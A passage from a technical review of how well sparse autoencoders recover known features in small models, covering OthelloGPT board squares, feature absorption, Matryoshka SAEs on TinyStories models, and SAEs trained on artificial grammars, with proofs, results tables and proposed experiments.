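More data might have helped Huben's SAE. One reader thought it was substantially undertrained, because longer training was still improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. But Karvonen and colleagues later used about 60 times as much data, and their typical best latent for a square probably still had an AUROC below 0.9. Inactive latents do not explain the missing features, since only 0.2 per cent of the latents in Huben's SAE never activated.

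The choice of layer mattered more, although the later layers still contain the board information. Hazineh and colleagues found that the model has already used this information by its last layers. Another researcher, who trained SAEs with 512 to 1,024 latents on the original OthelloGPT, also found more latents for single squares in the middle layers. In later layers, latents more often represented several neighbouring squares. If the model's representation changes with depth, a lack of single-square latents in late layers is not necessarily a training failure.

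### Why the sparsity penalty favours combinations

In the wizard-and-wand example, the L1 penalty favoured a merged latent, which worked because the two features always occurred together. Squares on a board vary separately, so one merged latent cannot replace two single-square latents, but a set of merged latents can.

Suppose c4 and d4 each hold either my disc or yours. A dictionary of single squares needs four latents, two of which are active in any position. A dictionary of pairs also needs four latents, one for each combination, but only one is active at a time. If the single-square features have perpendicular directions and strength 1, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the L1 penalty is 2 for the single squares and 1.41 for the pairs. A single linear map followed by a ReLU can compute the pair latents exactly. Each pair latent adds the activations along its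 two discs' directions, and a negative bias keeps it at zero unless both discs are present.

Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, commented on Huben's report that he expected an SAE to learn "A and B" and "A and not B" instead of A, even if the model represents A.

The saving grows with the size of the groups. This table assumes that the model has 192 perpendicular directions, one for each state of each square, and that the SAE divides the board into equal groups with one latent for every possible arrangement of a group:

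| Squares per group | Latents needed | Active latents | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 288 | 32 | 45 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 16 | 32 |
| 8 | 52,488 | 8 | 23 |

A dictionary of single squares has 64 active latents in every position because every square is always in some state. If a decoder bias represents an empty board, only the occupied squares need active latents, about 34 on average, and the penalty falls to about 48. Huben's SAE had no decoder bias, so it could not lower the penalty this way.

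Huben's SAE had about 122 active latents, so it could have used a separate latent for each of the board's 64 squares. Huben had accepted that level of sparsity for this reason. However, the L1 penalty was still lower when latents represented combinations of squares.

The data may increase the advantage of combinations. Another reader suggested that if long runs of discs of one colour are common, representing a whole run may give a lower loss than representing each square separately. The latent that Huben's team found for five white discs in a line fits this idea. If so, changing the games in the training data might matter more than changing the training method.

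This explanation also fits the finding that SAEs can reconstruct the board well even when their coverage is low. A complete set of pair latents would reconstruct every board perfectly, but each latent would fire only when both of its discs are present, so it would miss many of the positions that contain either one.

The L1 penalty alone does not explain why middle layers have more single-square latents. The board and the correlations between its squares are the same at every layer, so if the model represented squares the same way throughout, the penalty would favor combinations equally at every layer. The model's representation must also change across layers.

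### Absorption

When one feature implies another, the same penalty can cause absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved this for a parent feature with direction $f_1$ and a child feature with direction $f_2$. The parent is active whenever the child is, the directions are perpendicular, and both features have strength 1. The proof considers a family of SAEs in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

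| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

When only the parent feature is active, the parent latent has an activation of 1 and the child latent is silent. When both features are active, the parent latent has an activation of $1-\delta$ and the child latent has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is

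$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2 ,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. But the sum of the activations is $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the parent latent never activates on inputs that contain the child.

The proof assumes the child's decoder direction can grow longer than 1, which a standard SAE does not allow. If we shorten the direction to length 1, the child latent's activation must rise to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to compensate. The sum is then $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 without absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. The conclusion still holds, but full absorption reduces the sum by 0.59 instead of 1.

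The proof compares SAEs only within this family, so it does not show that training will produce the absorbing solution. Chanin and colleagues tested this by training an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent, but it learned full absorption when one feature could occur only with another.

Absorption was partial when the parent's strength varied. The parent's latent responded only weakly when the child was present, and not at all if the parent was also weak. Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy. When the child occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time, the parent latent's activation still dropped from 1 to 0.67 whenever both were present. These experiments gave the features far more room than Plascencia's test did, which may be why he found no such merged latents among his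 nested pairs.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in real language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B. They asked whether an SAE has a latent for the first letter of a word, which is easy to label. One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". A latent for "short" activated instead, and its decoder direction had a small component along the probe's direction for words starting with S. When the researchers set this latent to zero, the model got worse at naming the first letter. When they first removed the S component from the latent, setting it to zero had little effect, so the latent for "short" had taken over the information about the first letter.

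Every SAE tested showed some absorption, and in the public SAEs for Gemma the rate increased with dictionary size and sparsity. The measured rate is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect. Absorption doesn't depend on an explicit L1 penalty, since it occurred in TopK SAEs too.

In Othello, a line of white discs from F2 to F6 implies a white disc on F4. An SAE with a latent for the line could therefore leave its F4 latent inactive whenever the line is present. This would lower coverage, because the F4 latent would miss those positions. Board reconstruction would not get worse, because the line latent is a reliable sign of a white disc on F4.

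Absorption does not seem to affect every nested pair in Othello. A move can be legal only on an empty square, so a latent for the legal move could absorb the feature for the empty square. But several latents in Huben's SAE that seemed to detect legal moves turned out to detect empty squares, and scored well on legal moves only because many empty squares are legal moves. This is only weak evidence against absorption, because the SAE may have had no separate latents for legal moves to absorb the empty-square features.

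### Whether the model works with squares or patterns

The arithmetic so far depends on the assumption that the model represents single squares and the SAE distorts them. Combination latents might instead reflect what the model actually represents. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found evidence that OthelloGPT computes the board with many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board. They could not rule out that the model also uses a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it had learned only a collection of heuristics.

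*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a layer 1 neuron that follows one of these rules. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron changes the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 to "theirs". A neuron writes to the residual stream along one fixed direction, so this one updates all three squares together. An SAE latent for the three squares would match the neuron's effect but score badly as a detector for any one of them.

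The same paper measured how common such rules are. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each MLP neuron, using the state of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped as inputs. Each tree had a maximum depth of four splits. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A linear model that could add up only a few inputs did worse, which suggests that many neurons respond to specific combinations of squares.

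The researchers also tested whether the model uses these neurons as the trees describe. For each square, they chose a pattern of discs that makes a move there legal and set the matching neurons to zero. They compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of cases with the chosen pattern and 8 per cent with a different one. The neurons clearly help the model predict moves that these patterns make legal, but the probability often stayed above that threshold, so the model must have other ways of computing the move.

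This is good evidence that patterns are among the model's features, but it does not show that they have replaced single squares. Comparing a neuron's input weights with the probe directions for single squares also revealed which squares the neuron responds to, so the neurons seem to read single squares and combine them into patterns. Both kinds of feature could then be present in the residual stream after layer 5, and the sparsity penalty would affect which ones have latents in an SAE.

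Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, suggest that even a single square in a given state may not be the most basic unit. An ordinary probe learns 192 separate directions. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each of the three states, "mine", "yours" and "empty". It then uses a linear map to turn the activation into a matrix $B$ and scores each possible combination of square and state as

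$$r_s^{\top} B\, f_c .$$

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe was about 99 per cent accurate, with only 58 per cent as many parameters as the ordinary probe. When the ordinary probe was compressed to the same size by a generic method, it was only 85 per cent accurate. The squares' vectors also reflected the layout of the board, although the model is never given a board. About 60 per cent of the vectors closest to a square's vector belonged to neighbouring squares on the board, far more than in the control experiments. Using this probe to edit the activations changed the model's predicted moves correctly.

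Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself uses this factored form. The form alone would not prevent an SAE from finding single squares, because the board would still be a sum of 64 directions, one for each square in its current state. But the directions for neighbouring squares may overlap. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, a latent halfway between them has a cosine of 0.81 with each, compared with 0.71 if they are perpendicular. The overlap makes a blurred latent a better substitute for either square, but combining the two squares then reduces the penalty by only 0.39 instead of 0.59.

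The best evidence for single squares comes from *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026). They trained a model on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. The same moves can therefore lead to different boards. In most layers, the probe directions for the two games were very similar (cosine about 0.95). They could also change the model's representation of the board in one game almost as well with the other game's directions as with its own.

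The directions for a square differed more when the two games were more likely to disagree about it. In the last layer, the probability of disagreement accounted for 95 per cent of the variation between squares. So the model seems to adjust its representation one square at a time, which would be surprising if it represented only patterns. However, Chawla and colleagues used a separate linear probe for each square, which is more likely to reveal representations of squares than of patterns.

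They also found that an MLP in the middle of the network marks the squares where the two sets of rules give different results. Researchers who score an SAE against a list of board properties would not count a latent for this feature as a success, even if it matched the model's feature perfectly.

### Whether a missing square is a failure

Bloom's main objection to Huben's test was that researchers don't choose the categories a model uses to represent the game (its ontology). Apart from features for legal moves, he saw no clear reason to expect an SAE's latents to classify the board as a probe does. An SAE that finds other features may be working correctly.

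Huben agreed, but he thought the result still mattered. OthelloGPT might contain both an ontology that people understand and one that they don't. An SAE could then find many interpretable latents and still miss the categories that people care about. He worried that the same thing could happen with a much more capable AI system, where the missing categories might be important for safety. He meant his test as a single example that this can happen, and he softened the wording of his conclusions after Bloom's criticism.

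Bloom is right that a low count does not prove that an SAE has failed to recover the model's features. But the board-editing experiments support Huben's premise that the model has a human-readable description of the board. If researchers want an SAE to reveal that description without labels, a dictionary that splits it across many combinations is a practical failure, even if every latent is faithful to the model. Someone who did not already know the rules of Othello would struggle to work out from such latents that the board has 64 squares.

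### A possible definition of a single feature

The dispute would be easier to settle with a definition of a feature that does not depend on what people find natural. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose one in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a dictionary of $M$, and require that no combination of up to $2K$ directions nearly cancels out. If the data covers every combination of $K$ features in enough variety, this dictionary is essentially unique. No other dictionary that meets the requirement can describe the data exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and a smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ on some inputs. They call the features in the unique dictionary atoms.

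Under this definition, single squares have an advantage over pairs. The pair dictionary in the earlier example looks more efficient, but it does not meet the requirement because its directions are linearly dependent. Adding the directions for "both mine" and "both yours" gives the same vector as adding those for "mine, yours" and "yours, mine". Standard SAE training does not impose this requirement, so an SAE can still learn the pairs.

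However, the theorem does not prove that squares are atoms. It requires data in which every combination of $K$ features occurs, but a square can never hold both players' discs at once. It also requires the strengths of the features to vary, whereas a simple model of the board treats each state as either present or absent.

Peng and colleagues also derive predictions that researchers can test without knowing the atoms. If the number of active latents is suitable, dictionaries should recover more atoms as they grow, starting with the most common. Many latents in a small dictionary should therefore have matches in every larger one. In tests on two models that turn text into vectors, about 70 per cent of those in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger dictionaries.

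This sort of persistence is weaker evidence for atoms than it may appear, because a combination that the training objective always favours would also persist. The main test counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. A latent that merges two perpendicular features would just pass this threshold as a match for either one. The paper also reports results at other thresholds, and a stricter one would be needed to tell single squares from pairs.

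The theory also predicts that large dictionaries will have latents for both parent and child features, which seems to contradict the work on absorption. The two results rest on different assumptions about feature strength. Full absorption subtracts the child's strength from the parent latent's activation. Peng and colleagues allow the child to be stronger than the parent, so the difference could be negative, which a ReLU cannot represent.

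Their experiments gave some support to this prediction. The best latent for text beginning with the letter A became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then improved in the largest dictionaries. This decline disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that the limit on active latents caused the splitting. The same test on OthelloGPT could show whether single-square latents return when a large dictionary has enough active latents.

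### An experiment to separate the explanations

Bloom suggested training $k$-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that can use only $k$ of an SAE's latents. Researchers would train one for each board property, starting with $k = 1$ and gradually increasing $k$. Chanin and colleagues used this method to study first letters. Adding a second latent improved the detection of words starting with L, because one latent covered capital letters and another covered lowercase ones.

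As $k$, the number of latents the probe can use, increased, the F1 would stay low if poor training had destroyed the information about a square, but would approach that of an ordinary linear probe if the SAE had stored the information in combinations. The number of latents needed would also indicate the size of the combinations. With three possible states per square, detecting one disc takes 3 latents if each latent covers a pair of squares, 9 if each covers a group of three, and 27 if each covers a group of four. Zhang had to set ten latents to zero to remove one disc, which would fit groups of about three, though one case is weak evidence.

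Board reconstruction scores of up to 0.95 suggest that the best SAEs preserve most of the information about the board. But neither those scores nor sparse probes can show whether the combinations of squares come from the model or from the sparsity penalty. Testing that requires activations whose true features are known to be single squares.

Lee and colleagues built almost exactly this kind of dataset as a control for their probes. They gave each combination of square and state a random vector, took real positions from Othello games, and added up the 64 vectors for each position. Training an SAE on these sums instead of OthelloGPT's activations would keep the same board statistics but remove any patterns that the model had computed. Making the 192 vectors perpendicular, which is possible in 512 dimensions, would also rule out interference as a cause of failure.

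Researchers could then train identical SAEs on the artificial sums and on OthelloGPT's activations, using several penalties and dictionary sizes. If the SAEs learned combinations of squares from the artificial sums too, the penalty and the statistics of the game would be enough to explain the missing single-square features. If they recovered single squares from the sums but not from OthelloGPT, the cause would have to be in the model's activations, such as features for patterns or overlap between the directions for neighbouring squares. Repeating the comparison at each layer would show whether the drop in single-square latents in later layers comes from the model.

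## Models of simple stories and artificial grammars

Researchers have also tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on small models trained on children's stories and artificial grammars, which are closer to ordinary language. In the story models, a latent for a general property splits up as the dictionary grows. In the grammar models, latents matched known variables almost perfectly, but changing them had no effect on the output.

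### What a reader can guess about a story model

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) studied how small a language model could be and still write coherent English. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate short stories in words that a child of three or four would understand. Because simple requests produced very repetitive stories, each request included a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 basic words, and a random selection of requirements such as dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending.

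The TinyStories models, labelled as having 1 to 33 million parameters, write several paragraphs of consistent and almost perfectly grammatical text, but they are not equally capable. In one prompt, Lily likes cats and dogs, and her mother says no when she asks for a dog. The model with 33 million parameters continued with Lily asking her father for a cat, while one with 2.5 million continued with her asking her mother for a dog again. A feature that seems necessary for these stories may therefore exist in one model and not in another.

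Some features are still easy to guess, because a model could hardly predict the next word without them. It must track which characters are present, whether to call them "he" or "she", and whether a quotation is open. It must also track how far the story has progressed, because the opening and the moral use stock phrases. A short program can label most of these properties in the text.

Researchers can find gaps in a dictionary by checking it for features they guess the model has, but they can't show this way that the dictionary is complete. Suppose they guess 20 features and find an accurate latent for each. If the 20 were a random sample of the model's features, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the dictionary contained at least 86 per cent of all the features. But people guess features that are common and easy to name, and in the synthetic tests SAEs recovered the common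 features and missed the rare ones. The dictionary could therefore contain all 20 guessed features and still lack most of the features nobody guessed.

As in Othello, a missing latent counts against the SAE only if other evidence, such as a linear probe or another SAE, shows that the model represents the property.

### Labelling latents by hand

One of the earlier studies, *How polysemantic can one neuron be?* (Anders, 2024), took the simplest approach, reading through examples. It examined an SAE with 32,768 latents that other researchers had trained on the last MLP of a two-layer TinyStories model. About 30 latents were active on each token. On a few sample stories, running the model on the SAE's reconstructions raised its loss by about 25 per cent, while zeroing the MLP raised it by 115 per cent. Loss recovered was therefore about 0.78, so the SAE failed to capture a fair amount of what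 the MLP contributes to the model's predictions.

Anders examined how many latents can share one neuron. Each latent's decoder direction has a component for every neuron in the MLP, and for 475 latents the largest component belonged to neuron 703. The overlap is weaker than this count may imply, because for most latents even the ten largest components together made up less than half of the direction. Still, one can learn little from a single neuron's activity about what the model has detected.

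Anders labelled about 100 of these latents that had large activations and another 50 that were most closely aligned with neuron 703. Many of the labels are predictable, such as "once upon a time" openings, the moral of the story, excitement that leads to an exclamation mark, verbs ending in "-ing", and objects in a particular context. The latents most closely aligned with the neuron were harder to interpret.

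The labels are based on the ten strongest activations of each latent, so they show little about precision at weaker activations and nothing about recall. A bug in the same study gives another reason for caution. For a while, the SAE received activations from the first layer's MLP, although it had been trained on the second's, and the top examples sometimes still looked interpretable. Anders wondered whether the two layers store features along similar directions. Another possibility is that coherent examples are easy to find in such repetitive text. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found the exact phrase "once upon a time" in 59 per cent of the TinyStories dataset.

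### A latent for female words develops holes

In *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Noa Nabeshima compared ordinary SAEs with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents, all trained on a four-layer TinyStories model. One latent in the 300-latent SAE was active on female names, on "she", "her" and "girl", and on rarer words such as "queen", "aunt" and "doll".

The 1,000-latent SAE had a very similar latent, but it often did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which each had their own latent. This is absorption, the failure that Chanin and colleagues found with first letters. In larger SAEs with the same L0, many latents for particular names replaced the general latent, which Nabeshima calls fragmentation. Someone who saw only the activations of such an SAE could not tell that the model treats some names as female.

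This is strong evidence of a failure even without a complete list of features. Both SAEs trained on the same activations, and the smaller one recovered the property, so the activations must have contained it. The larger SAE's decoder directions for "Lily" and "Sue" probably still contain a component for "female", but a researcher would have to know about that component to look for it.

Choosing a small SAE doesn't solve the problem, because its latents don't distinguish Lily from Sue. A researcher tracing how the model picks a pronoun may need the general latent at one point in the network and the latent for a particular name at another.

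### Training on prefixes of the dictionary

Nabeshima's remedy is to make the general latents work without the specific ones during training. Put the latents in a fixed order and call the first $\ell$ of them a prefix. A Matryoshka SAE minimises the sum of the ordinary losses for several prefixes at once:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{\ell \in P}\Big(\|x - \hat{x}_\ell\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S_\ell(x)\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

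Here $\hat{x}_\ell$ is the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ latents alone, $S_\ell$ is a sparsity penalty on those latents, and $P$ is a set of ten prefix lengths, one of which always covers the whole dictionary. Training draws the other nine at random for each batch, with short prefixes more likely. It also keeps reordering the latents so that those contributing most to the reconstruction come first. Because the prefixes share most of the computation, training takes only about 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE.

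A small calculation shows why this discourages absorption. It assumes that a parent and a child feature have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and it uses an L1 penalty for simplicity (Nabeshima used a logarithmic one). When both latents are available, absorption lowers the penalty by about $0.59\lambda$ on every input that contains the child. In a prefix that includes the parent latent but not the child latent, a hole in the parent latent leaves nothing active on these inputs, and the squared error is 2. Without the hole, the parent latent reconstructs its share of the vector, so the squared error is 1 and the penalty is $\lambda$. The hole therefore raises the prefix's loss by $1 - \lambda$.

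With $\lambda = 0.1$, absorption lowers the loss by 0.059 on the full dictionary but raises it by 0.9 on a prefix that includes the parent latent and leaves out the child. It no longer reduces the average loss once about 6 per cent of the prefixes that include the parent leave out the child.

The same calculation suggests that the method could fail when two latents are close together in the order, because few random prefixes will end between them. Nabeshima suspects that absorption can persist in such cases, particularly when the child occurs about as often as the parent does without it.

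### The toy model of nested features

Nabeshima first tested the method on artificial vectors. The planted features form a tree, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and each branch has its own probability. Every feature has a strength of about 1, and their directions are perpendicular to one another in a 30-dimensional space. Each SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features.

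In the ordinary SAE, parent latents were inactive whenever one of their children was active. The Matryoshka latents were active whenever the matching features were, and their decoder directions closely matched the planted ones. Nabeshima could not explain why the Matryoshka parent latents responded slightly more strongly when a child was present.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the test in 20 dimensions with 20 latents and got the same result. Inputs had an average of 1.23 active features, and training pushed the Matryoshka SAE towards the same number. The published settings list this target only for the Matryoshka SAE, but that is unlikely to explain why it did better than the ordinary SAE, since Chanin and colleagues had already shown that ordinary SAEs learn absorption on this kind of data.

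Success here doesn't show that an SAE can handle superposition, because no two features overlap. In the crowded synthetic test with equally common features, a Matryoshka SAE recovered almost none of them. Training on prefixes corrects one fault of the sparsity penalty and can't be expected to correct the others.

The toy model assumes that, in the correct dictionary, a parent latent stays active when a child is present. Nabeshima lists this assumption among the open questions and asks whether researchers should want an SAE to learn those features.

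### Matryoshka SAEs on the story model

For the story model, Nabeshima trained ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on 100 million tokens, about a third of the dataset. Each SAE had about 25,000 latents and an L0 of 15, 30 or 60. At an L0 of 30, the Matryoshka SAE had a latent whose activations correlated at 0.98 with those of the female-words latent from the 300-latent SAE. The closest latent in the ordinary SAE was active only on forms of "she". Besides its general latent for female words, the Matryoshka SAE had separate latents for Lily and Sue.

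For each latent in the small ordinary SAEs, Nabeshima found the most correlated latent in each large SAE, then averaged these correlations. In comparisons with the smaller reference SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs scored higher at most points in the network. The exceptions were the residual stream before the first layer and the output of the first attention step.

This score measures agreement between SAEs, not recovery of true features, because the expected latents come from the small SAEs and may not match the model's features. Training also causes some of the agreement, since the first 300 latents of a Matryoshka SAE must often reconstruct the activations alone, which is almost the same task that the 300-latent SAE trained on. The female-words latent is more convincing than the average because anyone can check it against the text.

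Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction. At the same L0, a Matryoshka SAE often explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE 0.4 times its size (roughly 10,000 latents). Nabeshima argues that comparing at a fixed L0 is unfair to SAEs that avoid absorption, because a parent and child together use one active latent with absorption and two without it. Other shortcomings are harder to dismiss, as some latents still seemed to have holes, and the weaker activations of Matryoshka latents were sometimes less interpretable than those of ordinary ones.

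The benefit extends beyond children's stories. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, both with 65,536 latents and about 40 active per token. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70 per cent of the variance and the BatchTopK SAE 72 per cent. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested loss does not guarantee that separate training runs learn the same features.

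### A story model with a known list of units

No study appears to have scored an SAE on an ordinary TinyStories model against a complete list of the model's features, because nobody has such a list. The nearest substitute is a model designed so that the list is known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on TinyStories and gave each MLP 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active could contribute at any position. Each contributing neuron adds its own fixed vector to the MLP's output, so the output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a known list, as an SAE assumes.

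The neurons also seem to be interpretable. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons from its strongest activations, then used the description to predict which other passages would activate it. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing. The neurons also affect the model's predictions. For the prompt about a hungry boy called Jack who goes looking for something to do, 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95 per cent of the probability that the model gives to "eat".

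The researchers then trained a TopK SAE on the output of the third layer's MLP, with 8,192 latents and eight active, both the correct numbers. The average cosine between a neuron's vector and its closest decoder direction was 0.465. With that many random directions in 256 dimensions, it would be about 0.24 by chance. A latent that blended four or five perpendicular vectors equally would have a cosine of 0.45 to 0.5 with each of them. Changing the number of active latents, or using a BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAE, did not raise the average above 0.469.

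A transcoder did better, scoring 0.709. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from its input, so it must learn when each vector is used as well as which vectors add up to the output. It still did better when its rule for choosing active latents differed from the model's, so the similarity between its design and the model's does not fully explain the result.

This is the most worrying result from any story model, because the SAE had the right size and sparsity, and data that fitted its assumptions. It agrees with the synthetic tests in which SAEs reconstructed the data well without recovering the true features, but here the vectors come from a trained network. The evidence is limited because the average weights rare and common neurons equally, the list covers only the units of one MLP rather than everything the model represents in its residual stream, and the model is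 unusual by design.

The same study helps explain neurons like Anders's number 703. When the researchers trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, each ordinary neuron mixed roughly 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. One ordinary neuron combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns.

### Labels from the way the text was made

Researchers can also build a reference list by recording what each story was meant to contain. Eldan and Li released a version of TinyStories in which each story comes with some of the instructions used to generate it, such as words to include or a request for a bad ending. Finke and colleagues extended this approach in SimpleStories, a set of two million stories in English and two million in Japanese. Each story is labeled with its theme, topic, style and narrative feature, for example "betrayal", "pirates", "noir"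 and "a twist ending".

The labels record what the writing model was prompted to include, which may differ from what it wrote. Another language model, given 200 of the stories, identified the labelled topic 49 per cent of the time, but the theme only 22.5 per cent of the time, the narrative feature 15.5 per cent and the style 14.5 per cent. These figures are well above chance, and several options overlap, such as the topics "hidden treasures" and "treasure hunts".

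Linear probes on all but the smallest SimpleStories model recovered the labels better than the judge did, so the models represent at least part of this information. Probes on a network with random weights still reached about 40 per cent of the accuracy of those on the trained one, presumably because single words such as "pirate" reveal the topic. Finke and colleagues tested only probes. To score SAE latents, researchers would also have to choose how to combine each latent's activations across tokens, because a label describes a whole story. Simple averaging worked poorly even for the probes.

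Labels for single sentences are cleaner. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses pairs of a grammatical position and a word, such as "the subject is *actor*", as the concepts that latents should detect, and scores the latents effectively by AUROC. TopK SAEs scored lower than SAEs that received the labels during training. This is unsurprising, as the paper acknowledges, because nothing in a TopK SAE's training indicates which concepts will be tested.

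### Artificial grammars

An artificial grammar supplies an exact label for every symbol. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, used three of them:

- Dyck-2 consists of correctly nested brackets of two kinds.
- Expr consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first. Operators take one, two or three arguments, and the arguments are digits or further expressions.
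- English is a small grammar with six parts of speech, ten words for each, and only subject-verb-object sentences.

A single counter of the expressions still needed is enough to check an Expr string. It starts at 1, and each symbol that takes $n$ arguments changes it by $n - 1$. In the string "two-argument operator, one-argument operator, 3, 7", the counter goes from 1 to 2, stays at 2, then drops to 1 and finally to 0, which means the expression is complete.

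The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with 128 dimensions on each grammar, and more than 99 per cent of the strings the models generated were valid. They then trained SAEs with 128 to 1,024 latents on the output of the first layer. After inspecting latents by hand and guessing what each one detected, they measured the correlation between its activation and the guess:

| Grammar | Property | Correlation |
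|---|---|---|
| Expr | Exactly one more expression is needed | 0.97 |
| Expr | The symbol is the last in the string | 0.98 |
| English | Adverb | 1.00 |
| English | Adjective | 0.99 |
| English | Verb | 0.96 |
| English | Conjunction | 0.93 |
| Dyck-2 | Eleven or more brackets are open | 0.92 |
| Dyck-2 | No bracket of one kind is open | 0.93 |
| Dyck-2 | No bracket of the other kind is open | 0.81 |

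These are excellent matches, but the researchers looked for them only in SAEs with good reconstructions, so the table shows what the best SAEs can find. A known variable also may not appear in the expected form. No listed latent represents the number of open brackets, but one detects whether that number has passed a threshold, and others match an opening bracket with its closing partner. Menon and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model keeps some kind of count, though not necessarily in the way a programmer would implement it.

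Nouns and pronouns are missing from the table, possibly because the grammar allows exactly the same words after a noun as after a pronoun in the same position. A model can therefore predict the next word without distinguishing which of the two came before it. The lack of a latent for pronouns might reflect the model correctly, even though "pronoun" is one of the categories used to generate the data.

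The results depended heavily on details of training. Menon and colleagues ran each model on the SAE's reconstructions and measured the percentage of generated strings that were still valid. These are the averages for TopK SAEs:

| Normalisation | Dyck-2 | Expr | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 100 | 92 |
| Inputs | 50 | 100 | 81 |
| Inputs and decoder, with an extra bias | 3 | 69 | 50 |
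| Inputs and reconstructions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SAEs with an L1 penalty averaged below 2 per cent in ten of the 12 cases, and their best average was 33 per cent. These averages cover all penalties and dictionary sizes, so some badly chosen penalties may have lowered them. The latent for the last symbol in Expr came from an L1 SAE, so Menon and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that these SAEs consistently failed to yield interpretable latents.

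*Projecting Assumptions* (2025), a later study of the English grammar, points to one reason why no single setting suits every input. The activations for each part of speech form a separate cluster, and some clusters take more dimensions to describe than others. A TopK SAE therefore needs a different $k$ for each part of speech, but it has to use the same $k$ for all of them.

### Latents that match a variable but change nothing

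Menon and colleagues tested whether the models use what these latents detect by fixing a latent at a chosen value and letting the model generate text. In English, an adjective can only precede a noun, so if the adjective latent controlled the prediction, a high value should have produced many more nouns. They tried 11 values, from the latent's maximum to the negative of that maximum, and neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences visibly changed.

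The counter in Expr gave the same result. The researchers gave the model four incomplete strings, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. The model produced the correct number every time, whether they set the latent for "exactly one more" to its maximum, to zero or to the negative of its maximum.

A correlation of 0.97 therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses a latent. But these tests changed one latent at a time, and other latents may carry the same information. Most of the SAEs in the table of matches allowed 128 active latents in a 128-dimensional space, which is hardly sparse, so the model could still get the adjective information from the rest of the reconstruction. This explanation fits less well for the Expr counter, whose matching latent came from an SAE with only 16 active latents. A sensible next step would be to repeat the grammar tests on groups of latents, as Zhang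 did for discs in Othello.

Menon and colleagues tried to build causal influence into training instead. Let $g$ be the part of the model that turns latent activations into output scores, and let $l_1$ and $l_2$ be the latent activations for two similar tokens in the same string. They added a term to the loss that penalises the difference between

$$g\big(\mu l_1 + (1-\mu) l_2\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mu\, g(l_1) + (1-\mu)\, g(l_2),$$

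with $\mu$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. A small change in the latents should then produce a proportionate change in the output.

In the English grammar, latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs now had the expected effects. Raising the adjective latents produced more nouns, and raising the verb latents produced fewer verbs. The share of grammatical sentences also fell sharply, which the researchers took as a sign that correlated features are hard to separate. But part of the drop was unavoidable, because they fixed the latents at every position and in this grammar a noun can't directly follow another noun. Changing a latent at a single position would be a fairer test.

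In Dyck-2 and Expr, the new loss left no interpretable latents. It rewards latents whose effect on the output is nearly linear. An adjective has such an effect because the same words can follow it wherever it appears. Keeping track of open brackets depends on attention, which is far from linear, so the loss that made some latents causal also made the SAE less likely to learn the counters that Dyck-2 and Expr require.

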